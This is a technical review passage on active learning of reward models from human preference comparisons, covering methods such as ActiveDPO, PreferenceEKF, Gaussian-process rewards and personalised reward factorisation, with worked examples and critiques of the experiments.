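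Finding the best set of several hundred comparisons would take far too long, so they approximate it. For each pair, they calculate how much the determinant for the whole pool would fall if that pair had slightly less weight, then select the pairs with the largest effect. Because this scores each pair separately, two nearly identical pairs can both get a high score.

In their experiments, three language models with 2 to 8 billion weights turned prompts and responses into lists of numbers, and a small network learned the rewards from these. The data were Anthropic's collections of helpful and harmless conversations, and existing reward models supplied the preferences in place of people. In each round, the program selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates, which is between one in 160 and one in 20, compared with Gleave and Irving's one in 16.

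Shen and colleagues compared eight methods over five runs. The two versions of D-optimality ranked new responses most accurately and were best at picking one response out of 500. Their results also varied less between runs. Choosing the pairs closest to 50% was among the weaker methods, as was choosing those with the largest difference in estimated reward. D-optimality did even better with smaller batches, perhaps because they leave less room for near-duplicates.

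Comparing responses to different prompts usually improved the results further, for all the methods. A reward model can easily compare a recipe with a poem, but a person may find the comparison strange and judge it inconsistently. The experiments don't show whether such comparisons would also improve the results with human labellers.

The method also depends on good features. It ignores uncertainty about the earlier layers, so if these don't distinguish two kinds of response, the program cannot detect that it should ask people to compare them. Shen and colleagues suspect that the method works well because a pretrained language model already provides features from which a nearly linear function can predict the reward.

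### Gradients of a whole language model

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) includes the earlier layers in its estimate. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. ActiveDPO chooses the pair with the largest √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is the difference between the gradients of the two rewards and V is the sum of zzᵀ over the pairs already chosen. Neural-ADB uses essentially the same measure. Unlike the Fisher information, this measure leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so it does not give a lower score to a pair with an obvious answer.

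A full gradient would have billions of entries. Lin and colleagues calculate the gradient only for a small set of added weights, 1% to 2% of the model's size, and then use a random matrix to compress it to 8,192 numbers. Using fewer numbers gave worse results, and using more did not improve them. They also scale all gradients to the same length, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the program would otherwise favour short ones.

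They tested the method on summaries and long answers to questions, with three language models and 50 labels per round. Models trained on the comparisons it chose usually produced responses with higher rewards than models trained on comparisons chosen at random or by two other active methods. For summaries with Llama 2, the methods performed about equally by the last round. Reward models both labeled the comparisons and graded the results, so the experiments measure how well the method learns a reward model's preferences rather than a person's. The theoretical error bound applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and only an informal argument extends it to language models.

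### How PreferenceEKF works

Zhou and Biyik also consider all the layers, but only a small number of directions in the space of weights. Their method, PreferenceEKF, takes its name from the extended Kalman filter, which engineers use to track things such as a vehicle's position from noisy measurements. In PreferenceEKF, the weights take the place of the position and each answer is a measurement. The method has six steps:

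1. A computer trains the full network on eight labelled comparisons, with 420 steps of gradient descent. It discards the weights from the first 20 steps and saves every second set after that, 200 in all.
2. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition extracts 200 directions from the saved weights, starting with the direction in which they vary most. These directions form the columns of a matrix A.
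3. From then on, 200 numbers z determine all the weights through θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the last saved set.
4. The program starts with a Gaussian posterior for z, with mean zero and a variance of 0.07 in every direction.
5. It draws 100 values of z, converts each into a full network and calculates the information gain of the pairs in the pool. The person answers the question with the highest score.
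6. The program updates the Gaussian with this answer and returns to step 5.

For the network with 5,377 weights, the covariance matrix shrinks from 28.9 million entries to 40,000. The matrix A adds 1.1 million entries, but its size grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

The update in step 6 uses the mean μ and the covariance C of the current Gaussian. Let ŷ be the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The row of numbers H records how strongly ŷ depends on each entry of z. The program treats the answer as ŷ plus Gaussian noise with variance V, and calculates

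S = HCHᵀ + V and K = CHᵀ/S.

The new mean is μ + K(y − ŷ), and the new covariance is C − KSKᵀ.

Suppose there is one direction, with C = 0.07, V = 0.07 and H = 1, and the prediction is 50%. Then S is 0.14 and K is 0.5. If the person prefers the first clip, the mean rises by 0.25 and the variance halves to 0.035. If the network had predicted this answer with 95% probability, H would be 0.19, because the logistic curve is flatter there. The mean would then rise by 0.009 and the variance would fall by 3.5%.

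The update uses only the newest answer, so the program doesn't have to store old ones or retrain on them. Because the logistic curve is not a straight line, the program recalculates H around the new mean and repeats the update five times. It also adds 0.0001 to every variance before each new answer, so that later answers can still change the weights.

The noise variance is a weak point. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with predicted probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, but Zhou and Biyik use 0.07 for every question. Whenever p is between about 8% and 92%, the program treats the answer as more reliable than it is. Zhou and Biyik found that the method was sensitive to all of its noise settings. When they assumed too little noise and too much initial uncertainty, the predictions improved over the first few questions and then steadily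 got worse.

### Twelve simulated tasks

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot movements. The tasks include walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. For each task, the program could choose from 150,000 pairs of short clips and received 60 answers in addition to the eight from the warm-up. A simulated person answered according to the Bradley–Terry model and picked the worse clip about 5% to 15% of the time. They repeated every test with 12 random seeds and measured the probability the reward model assigned to the answers to 3,000 new comparisons.

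PreferenceEKF was compared with ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling. Last-layer sampling trains the whole network as usual, then draws many settings of the last layer's weights from their posterior, without assuming the posterior is Gaussian. The draws come from a long random walk, which takes a lot of computation.

PreferenceEKF was the fastest method. With chosen questions, it took 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling. It was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. Much of the difference arises because the other methods reprocess all earlier answers after each new one. When Zhou and Biyik limited the other methods to the same amount of computation per answer as PreferenceEKF, ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences. Last-layer sampling still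 worked but was slower.

PreferenceEKF can also draw more samples with little extra computation. In a separate test, its final predictions gave the person's actual answers a typical probability of 75% to 80%, whether it used 5 samples or 150. An ensemble, which requires training every network, reached 60% with 5 networks and 73% with 100.

### Computation saved and labels saved

Zhou and Biyik measured label efficiency by the area under the learning curve, which is larger if a method predicts well early on. The table shows how much each method gained from choosing its questions, and PreferenceEKF's lead when both methods did so. The p-values come from one-sided tests, and a small value means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

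| Method | Gain from choosing questions | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF performed about as well with random questions as with chosen ones, as Zhou and Biyik also conclude. The averages imply that PreferenceEKF with random questions was about 0.04 ahead of an ensemble with chosen ones. With random questions for both, its lead would have been about 0.16. PreferenceEKF therefore needed fewer labels mainly because it learned more from the same answers.

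PreferenceEKF often predicted much better than the other methods after only the eight warm-up comparisons, so part of its lead came before the first question. The other methods may have overfitted to those eight comparisons. PreferenceEKF's later updates can change the weights in only 200 directions, which also makes overfitting harder. This subspace probably isn't needed to reduce the number of labels, because last-layer sampling did about as well without one. Its main advantage over last-layer sampling is that it requires less computation.

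PreferenceEKF shows that calculating the information gain for a network with thousands of weights takes a reasonable time. The ensemble benefited greatly from chosen questions, which shows that active learning can help such a network. Both results count against the claim by Bıyık and colleagues that a neural network's many parameters prohibit active learning or make it useless. However, improving how the network learns from random questions may save more labels than choosing the questions.

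The choice of acquisition function also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik chose questions by disagreement between the samples, or by how uncertain the answer was, PreferenceEKF did no better overall than with random questions. With disagreement, it did much worse than with random questions on two tasks, one with the robotic hand and one with a large maze.

The exact directions of the subspace seem to matter less. If the network were linear in its weights, eight comparisons could move the weights in only eight directions, so many of the 200 directions may reflect small, accidental changes. This may be one reason random directions did just as well once there were enough of them. Random directions also make the warm-up unnecessary. PreferenceEKF with random directions and no initial labels still predicted better than the other methods.

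Zhou and Biyik also ran two tests on more complicated data. The first used recordings of real robot arms, and each comparison paired a successful attempt with a failed one, with the successful attempt always labeled better. PreferenceEKF and last-layer sampling did best. The second used images. They first trained a pretrained image network on 150 comparisons, then applied the subspace only to the layers that turn its output into a reward. PreferenceEKF did about as well as an ensemble, and choosing the questions helped on some of the three tasks but not others. They say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models as large as those used for language.

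Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik used the reward models to train simulated robots on the recorded movements, the active versions of all five methods gave similar results, equal to or slightly worse than those with the true reward. The recordings may be part of the reason, because if they show only expert behaviour, a robot can do well by imitating them and largely ignoring the reward.

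### Answers from many people

Zhou and Biyik repeated the 12 tasks with answers that other researchers had collected from many people. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik think the likely reason is that the labellers had different preferences, which a Gaussian cannot represent because it has only one peak. They suggest particle filters, which can represent several peaks, as a possible solution.

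A posterior with more peaks may still not be enough, because ensembles can already settle on several peaks and they failed too. All five methods assume that a single reward function produced every answer, so the peaks represent different guesses about that one function. If half of the labellers prefer a fast robot and the other half a careful one, more answers will give a more precise estimate of a compromise that none of them prefers. To learn both preferences, a reward model would have to account for who gave each answer. The labellers may also have judged things that the robot's recorded state doesn't include, or made errors that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

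## Reward models built on a few features

Engineers can avoid most of the difficulties of neural network reward models by deciding in advance what the reward depends on. In the oldest approach, they pick a few features and define the reward as a weighted sum of them, so a person's comparisons only have to determine the weights. For simulated driving, this takes fewer than a hundred comparisons, but the model can't learn about anything the engineers left out, however many comparisons it is given.

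### Learning the weights of a driving reward

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used this approach in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to learn how people want a car to drive. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method in detail. The reward model has five features, which measure how close the car is to the edge of the road, whether it stays in its lane, its speed, its heading and how close it comes to another car. The reward is linear in these features but not in the raw measurements. For example, the speed feature is the squared difference from the speed limit, so the designer has already chosen the kind of curve that relates speed to reward.

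The method has four steps:

1. The program starts with a belief in which all weight vectors of length 1 or less are equally likely.
2. It draws a sample of weight vectors from its belief and uses them to search for a good question. A question consists of a starting situation, the movements of the other car, and two ways for the person's own car to drive.
3. The person chooses one of the two drives.
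4. The program multiplies the probability of each weight vector by the probability that this vector gave to the person's answer. It then returns to step 2.

Suppose the first drive is one unit faster than the second but one unit closer to the other car, and the person prefers the first. With weights of 0.6 for speed and 0.2 for distance, the first drive scores 0.4 higher than the second, so the probability of this answer is 60%. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it scores 0.6 lower, and the probability is 35%. If the two sets of weights were equally likely before the answer, the first set is now 1.7 times as likely as the second.

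The limit on the length of the weight vector also limits how confident the predictions can be. If the features of two drives differ by a vector of length 1, no allowed weights predict either answer with a probability above 73%. The designer's choice of units for the features therefore also determines how reliable people are assumed to be.

The program chooses each question by volume removal. The volume is the total probability left after step 4, before the program rescales it to 1. A question's score is the volume expected to be removed by whichever of its two answers removes less. Sadigh proves that this method removes at least 99% as much volume as the best possible strategy if it can ask 4.6 times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling the weights and assumes that the search always finds the highest-scoring question.

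In simulated driving, this method approached the true weights faster than a method that did not optimise its questions and a method that picked questions from a fixed list.

### Seventy answers for driving

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) reports that the original method took 79 seconds to find each question on a driving task. A person answering 70 questions would spend about an hour and a half waiting.

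Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to about 5.5 seconds by choosing ten questions at once. Their program scores 500,000 pairs of trajectories and keeps the best 200. It then finds the two most similar questions, discards the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten are left. Part of the saving comes from using a ready-made list of trajectories rather than designing new ones for every question.

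Choosing questions in batches should require some extra questions, because the program can't use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. In an artificial test with evenly spread features, the original method, which chooses one question at a time, needed fewer questions. But it did worse than the batch method on two of the simulated robot tasks, probably because its search for new trajectories got stuck on mediocre questions.

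Bıyık and Sadigh then asked ten people up to 150 questions about driving and about a robot that tosses a ball towards two baskets. Each task had four features. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for the tossing robot. Finding the direction of four weights to within 0.05 would take on the order of 17 questions if the answers were perfectly reliable, so 70 to 100 is plausible for people who sometimes make mistakes. These counts do not measure accuracy, however. Bıyık and Sadigh judged the driving by the car's behaviour in one situation, where its speed was fixed and it only had to steer.

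Four weights were enough to show differences between people. Most of the drivers had similar preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road. Some people who wanted the ball in the green basket preferred a throw that missed both baskets to one that landed in the red basket, because they saw the miss as an attempt at the green one.

In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) still describe learning from comparisons alone as very inefficient. They use demonstrations to form a rough initial belief about the reward, then refine it with comparisons. They call the reward function "high-dimensional", although it is linear in hand-chosen features.

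### What a weighted sum cannot express

In the mini-golf game of Bıyık and colleagues, a reward that is a weighted sum of speed and angle keeps rising in one direction, so the best shot is always at a corner of the range of possible shots. The weights can favour harder shots or shots further to the left, but not a moderate speed. A user whose favourite target is in the middle can answer thousands of questions without the robot ever aiming at it.

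Adding a feature for the distance to each target would help, but the designer would have to know where the targets are, and the robot in the experiment didn't have that information. Adding squares and products of the inputs doesn't require knowing the targets' locations, and it allows the reward to peak in the middle. This increases the number of weights from 2 to 5 for two inputs, from 4 to 14 for four, and from 10 to 65 for ten. Even then, the reward can have only one peak, so it can't represent the preferences of someone who likes two distant targets but dislikes the ones between them.

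### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats the reward of every outcome as an unknown number and assumes that the rewards of any group of outcomes follow a joint bell-shaped distribution. A function called the kernel determines how closely the rewards of two outcomes x and x′ are related. Bıyık and colleagues start from the kernel

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²),

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the features of the two outcomes. With θ = 1, the correlation between their rewards is 0.78 at a distance of 0.5, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. A comparison therefore provides information about similar shots but almost none about very different ones.

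To fix the reward of one arbitrary point a at zero, they subtract a second term from the kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − a‖² − θ‖x′ − a‖²).

When x = a, the two terms cancel, so the variance is zero and the reward there is certain. At a distance of 1 from a, the variance is already 0.86, compared with 1 in the original kernel.

To learn from the answers, the computer looks for the rewards f of the compared outcomes that maximise

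Σ log Φ((f(w) − f(l)) / (√2 σ)) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

Here w is the outcome the person chose and l is the one they rejected. The function Φ is the S-shaped probit curve, σ sets how noisy the answers are, and the matrix K contains the kernel's value for every pair of compared outcomes. The sum is higher when the rewards match the answers. The last term penalises rewards that differ a lot between similar outcomes.

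The computer then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centered on the best f, as in the Laplace approximation for neural networks. The approximation is safer here because this posterior has only one peak. The matrix is also smaller, with at most 160,000 entries after 200 comparisons, compared with 28.9 million for a network with 5,377 weights. To predict the reward of a new shot, the computer uses the kernel to combine the rewards of similar shots that people have already compared.

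The program chooses questions by information gain, for which there is an approximate formula that needs no sampling. Let m be the predicted reward difference between the two options, g the variance of that prediction, h the uncertainty of a yes/no answer in bits, and c = πσ² ln 2. The information gain is then about

h(Φ(m / √(2σ² + g))) − √(c / (c + g)) × exp(−m² / (2(c + g))).

If m = 0 and g = 2σ², this gives 0.28 bits. Two very similar shots must have similar rewards, so g is much smaller for them. At g = 0.2σ² the question gives only 0.04 bits, and comparing a shot with itself gives none. The formula Bıyık and colleagues print uses half as much noise in its second term as in its first, so at m = 0 and g = 2σ² it gives 0.41 bits instead of 0.28. This could change which question scores highest, but comparing a shot with itself still scores zero.

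### Driving, tossing and mini-golf

Bıyık and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers to up to 200 questions. The Driver task, a car simulation, had four features, and the Tosser task, in which a robot hits a falling capsule towards a basket, had two. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process eventually predicted as well as a linear model. When the true reward also included squares and products of the features, the Gaussian process did better than the linear model, whose results varied widely between runs. In both tasks, the Gaussian process learned significantly faster from chosen questions than from random ones.

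The linear model used only the original features in these tests. If it had also used their squares and products, it could have represented the true reward exactly, with 14 weights for Driver and 5 for Tosser. The tests therefore show that a linear model does badly with the wrong features. They do not show that a Gaussian process is better than a linear model with the right ones.

The mini-golf study tested the method with ten people. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions used as a test. They then rated each method's top-ranked shot from 1 to 9.

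| Method | Correct predictions | Rating of best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions was significantly better than the other two on both measures. The difference between 74% and 62% is only six of the 50 test answers, so the ratings are more convincing. The linear model predicted as many answers correctly as the Gaussian process with random questions, but its shots were rated much lower because it could only aim at the corners.

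### From four features to ten

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) added a simulated swimming robot with ten features. These were averages of the robot's joint angles, speeds and motor forces, and were not specially designed. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was improving but still worse than the linear model after 200 questions. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of features.

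They also want few features to limit computation. More features make computation a problem mainly because they require more comparisons and more candidate questions. The size of the matrix depends on the number of comparisons, not on the number of features, which affect the kernel only through a distance.

A Gaussian process removes the need to choose the shape of the reward function in advance, but the number of regions to learn about still grows exponentially with the number of features, as it did for the cube full of bumps. Suppose the kernel treats rewards as nearly unrelated when outcomes differ by more than a third of a feature's range. Two features then give about 3² = 9 regions to learn about separately, four give 81, and ten give 59,049. Two hundred answers could cover the first two cases but not the third. A kernel that relates more distant outcomes would leave fewer regions, but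 it would also rule out more of the reward functions a person might have.

A robot may need only the best trajectory, not the whole reward function. For this case, Bıyık and colleagues include in each question the trajectory that currently looks best and search only for a second one to compare it with. This reduces the time to find a question from 83 seconds to 0.12 seconds. With the swimming robot, their method led to better trajectories than the other methods throughout the 200 questions. In Driver, it was ahead at first, but ordinary information gain overtook it, probably because their method sometimes ignored regions that contained the best trajectory.

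### Learning the features

A designer can also train a neural network to find the features, then use people's comparisons to fit only the final weights. Brown, Coleman and colleagues did this with Bayesian REX, which they introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020). The method first trains a network on recordings of demonstrations, using tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting which action led from one video frame to the next. The rankings of the demonstrations also help train the features. The method then freezes every layer except the last.

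Freezing the features makes the posterior much easier to sample. The program adds up each feature over each demonstration once and stores the totals. Testing a new set of weights then takes only a few multiplications per demonstration, without running the network again. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. The method also needs few human labels. Ranking 12 demonstrations, for example, yields 66 comparisons. However, the features come mainly from tasks unrelated to what the person wants, so they may leave out details that matter to the person.

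In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021), the person instead teaches the robot a feature directly. For example, to teach a robot arm to keep away from a laptop, someone can guide the arm from above the laptop to a position far from it. A small network then learns a feature whose value falls steadily along this path. A path with 50 positions provides 1,225 ordered pairs, although these are strongly correlated. After that, the robot has to learn only one more weight. In the paper's experiments, this method needed less data than training a neural network to learn the whole reward from demonstrations, and the resulting rewards worked better in new situations.

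In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) build a reward model for language models from ten features that people can understand, such as helpfulness, correctness and readability. A network scores each response on every feature, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The network is trained on judgments of which of two responses is better on a single feature. An algorithm chooses the pair and the feature together to maximize information gain.

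Labelling 1,000 pairs completely would take 1,000 answers about overall preference and 10,000 about the ten concepts, so it helps to need fewer concept labels. Choosing which concepts to label by information gain improved the concept scores faster than choosing at random, while choosing the concepts with the most uncertain scores made little difference. However, all the methods predicted overall preferences with about the same accuracy. All the concept labels came from a language model based on GPT-4o, so the experiment does not show how consistently people would judge ten concepts.

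The better concept scores may have failed to improve the predictions because the network trains on concepts and overall preferences at the same time. It can then use a score labelled "readability" to store other information that helps predict preferences. The model is also less low-dimensional than its ten weights suggest, because the weights depend on the prompt, so that correctness can count for more in a mathematics question than in a poem. Laguna and colleagues use a language model to turn each text into 4,096 numbers, so even a linear function from those numbers to the ten weights would have 40,960 parameters to learn.

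### When a feature is missing

The main objection to all these models is that their features may leave out something the person cares about. Sadigh acknowledges that a designer can miss a feature, and the learned reward may then never match the true one. More answers can even make the problem worse, because the model becomes more confident in the wrong reward.

Suppose a passenger likes speed, with a weight of 1, and dislikes noise, with a weight of −2, but the model's only feature is speed. In all the drives she compares, each extra unit of speed adds one unit of noise. Going one unit faster changes her reward by 1 − 2 = −1, so the model learns a weight of −1 for speed. After 1,000 comparisons of drives that differ by one unit of speed, the standard error is about 0.07. The model predicts her answers as well as any model could, so nothing in the data indicates a mistake. If she then gets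 a quiet electric car, the model will make it drive slowly when she wants it to go fast.

If the missing feature varies independently of speed, its effect looks like noise in the answers. Suppose other differences between the drives add 3 to the reward of the faster one in half the comparisons and subtract 3 in the other half. When two drives differ by one unit of speed, she then chooses the faster one only 55% of the time. The fitted weight on speed is about 0.2 instead of 1, as if she hardly cared about speed, although she may answer each question quite consistently.

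Active learning can make a missing feature harder to find. If two drives have the same speed but different noise levels, a model based only on speed gives them equal rewards whatever the weight is. The information gain from comparing them is zero, so the program never selects that pair, although a person's answer could show that a feature is missing. A simple test would present ten such pairs to the same person twice, some time apart. If the model were right, the two answers would match for about half the pairs. Nine or more matches would have a probability of only about 1%, unless the person remembered their first answers. The test requires 20 answers and works only if the available drives include pairs in which the missing feature differs.

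Sadigh proposes a way to estimate how wrong a learned reward might be. If the model scores drive A 0.3 higher than drive B but the person prefers B, the model's errors on the two drives must differ by more than 0.3. From many such answers, the method estimates how large the errors usually are, then searches for the most dangerous human driving that errors of this size would allow.

With 100 comparisons, Sadigh chose an error limit of 0.1. In a lane change, the autonomous car remained safe up to an error of 0.11, so it passed the test. At an intersection, an error of 0.025 was enough to make a collision possible, so the car failed. The test shows where a missing feature could be dangerous but doesn't identify the feature. The method assumes that people never answer carelessly, so it counts every careless answer as an error in the model. It can also miss errors that appear only in situations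 unlike those compared, as with the quiet car.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues present a method that checks whether any of the available weights can explain a person's actions. If someone pushes a robot arm in a direction that no weights can explain, the method treats the push as weak evidence and hardly changes its estimate of the weights. This can prevent the robot from assigning high confidence to the wrong weights, but it doesn't identify what the person wanted.

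The same check is harder with comparisons because each gives only one of two answers, while a push has a direction and a strength. A model with ten features can fit any ten answers perfectly if the pairs differ in ten independent directions, so a poor fit can appear only after more answers. Even then, the robot still needs the missing feature. The person could teach it by guiding the arm, as with the laptop, but only if they know what is missing and can show it with a movement.

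## Reward bases shared across people

An engineer who picks a reward model's features by hand may leave out something people care about. Reward factorization instead learns the features from many people's comparisons. The model then needs only a few weights for each new person, and fitting those weights can take 10 or 20 comparisons instead of hundreds. However, learning the features takes thousands of comparisons from other people, and personal weights have so far improved predictions very little when real people make the comparisons.

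For person u, the reward of response y to prompt x is

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Here φ is a neural network with K outputs, called reward bases, and w_u is a list of K weights. Everyone shares the network, and only the weights differ between people.

Suppose there are two bases, brevity and formality. Anna's weights are 2 and −1, and Ben's are −1 and 2. If response A is one unit briefer and one unit more formal than B, A's reward is 1 higher for both of them, and each picks A 73% of the time. If A is one unit briefer but one unit less formal, its reward is 3 higher for Anna and 3 lower for Ben, so Anna picks A 95% of the time and Ben 5%. A single reward model fitted to both people would predict a 50% chance of picking A in this second case.

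### How PReF learns the bases

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) calls its version PReF. It arranges the answers in a table with one row per person and one column per pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if the second. If the model is right, K weights per person and K numbers per pair explain the whole table. With 84 people, 100 pairs and 8 bases, that makes 8 × (84 + 100) = 1,472 numbers instead of 84 × 100 = 8,400 separate reward differences.

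Learning the weights and the bases together is difficult because the formula multiplies them, so training can get stuck in many different poor solutions. PReF therefore works in three steps:

1. A singular value decomposition splits the table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a list of numbers for the people multiplied by a list of numbers for the pairs. The program keeps the K strongest patterns.
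2. The network φ learns to predict each pair's K numbers from the text, so that it can also score new responses.
3. The program adjusts the network and everyone's weights together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model, with a penalty on large weights.

The penalty is useful because doubling every base reward and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Without either the penalty or the decomposition, results varied more between training runs.

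The decomposition works only if many people judge the same pairs, which is rare in existing data. In PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, the participants did not judge the same responses. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the participants, using the profiles the participants had written of themselves. Simulating 50 people for each of 2,262 prompts produced about 110,000 answers, or 3% of the full table.

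### Fifteen questions for a new person

Once the network is fixed, finding a new person's weights is a logistic regression with K features. The program calculates its uncertainty about a pair with the same formula as Zhao and Jun, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), except that z is now the difference in base rewards and H includes the penalty on large weights. Suppose H is diagonal, with entries 4 for brevity and 1 for formality. The uncertainty is 0.5 for a pair that differs by one unit of brevity and 1 for a pair that differs by one unit of formality, so the program chooses the formality pair for the person to compare. Instead of searching a fixed pool, it can also calculate the most uncertain direction and have a language model write two responses that differ in that direction.

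In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. A reward model trained only on one simulated person's answers needed over 500 answers to perform as well.

Some of these simulations used a data set called Attributes, in which GPT-4o simulates 84 people, each with two traits, such as preferring concise answers and preferring humorous ones. The table shows how often the simulated people preferred a personalised response to an ordinary one. VPL is an earlier method that condenses a person's answers into a list of numbers and feeds it to the reward network. PAL scores each response by its distance from the person's ideal point.

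| Answers from the person | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with instructions that PRISM's participants had written to tell a chatbot how to behave. Responses that followed these instructions won 61.9% of comparisons with ordinary responses. PReF won 76.7% after 5 answers and 80.2% after 10.

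Language models both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so these figures measure how well PReF recovers differences that the researchers wrote into the simulation. The simulated people in Attributes differ only in their two traits, while real people may agree on most things and differ in ways that are hard to describe.

### The study with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, although their chart of individual results shows 25. All were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. For each of 30 prompts, each volunteer compared two responses. The program chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the person's weights, using bases learned from the simulated people in Attributes. In the other 15, which used random prompts, the volunteer compared an ordinary GPT-4o response with a version revised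 to suit them. The volunteers did not know that the two halves had different purposes.

Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. That interval is about twice as wide as 420 comparisons would have given if every volunteer had had the same 67% chance of preferring it, so people probably differed a lot. Some preferred the personalised version almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

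The study had no control condition in which volunteers saw a revision meant for somebody else. Most volunteers might have preferred a more engaging response, for example, whatever their weights were. The 67% therefore combines the effect of personalisation with any general preference for the revised responses. The study also didn't test whether 15 random questions would have worked as well as the 15 chosen ones.

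### LoRe and a formatting error

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version that does not need people to judge the same pairs. A pretrained reward model turns each response into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns K weighted sums of these numbers as its bases. Each person's weights on the bases must be zero or positive and add up to 1, so a personal reward is a weighted average of the bases.

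Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on new people in three data sets:

| Data | Answers per new person | One reward model for everyone | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting (simulated) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The percentages show how often each model predicted the preferred response. For the Reddit summaries, the bases came from 20 people with 150 comparisons each. The simulated people in PersonalLLM suit LoRe especially well because their rewards are weighted averages of ten existing reward models, the structure LoRe assumes.

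The PRISM result would be remarkable if correct, since four yes/no answers contain at most four bits of information. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a bug in the code that Bose and colleagues released. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks around it, so a model could recognise the rejected response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it started from. They also report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies. It is unclear which of the three results it changed, so none of them is strong evidence for personalisation.

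### Keeping track of uncertain weights

LoRe and PReF both produce a single estimate of each person's weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that an estimate from a handful of answers should come with a measure of its uncertainty. Their method uses a network to turn each of a person's comparisons into a bell-shaped distribution over possible preferences, then multiplies the distributions so that more certain comparisons count for more. For example, if one comparison gives a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another gives one with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the combined distribution has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.89.

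Each reward basis also has a bell-shaped distribution, and a basis gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the person's. The program makes less confident predictions when the bases with the most weight give different scores. Suppose two bases have equal weight for a person, and one scores response A 4 units above response B while the other scores it 2 units below. On average, A is 1 unit ahead, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the person chooses it. Accounting for the difference between the bases reduces this to 62%.

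A weakness of the formula for combining comparisons is that the combined standard deviation depends only on the separate standard deviations, not on whether the comparisons agree. Two comparisons that give estimates of 0 and 10 produce as narrow a distribution as two that both give 5. Contradictory answers can still lower the program's confidence indirectly, by placing the person between several bases.

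Lee and colleagues tested the method on the same three collections as LoRe, using a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, and report that it predicted preferences better than LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL. It also calculates a new person's weights in one pass through the network. But it takes the person's comparisons as given, rather than using the uncertainty to choose questions.

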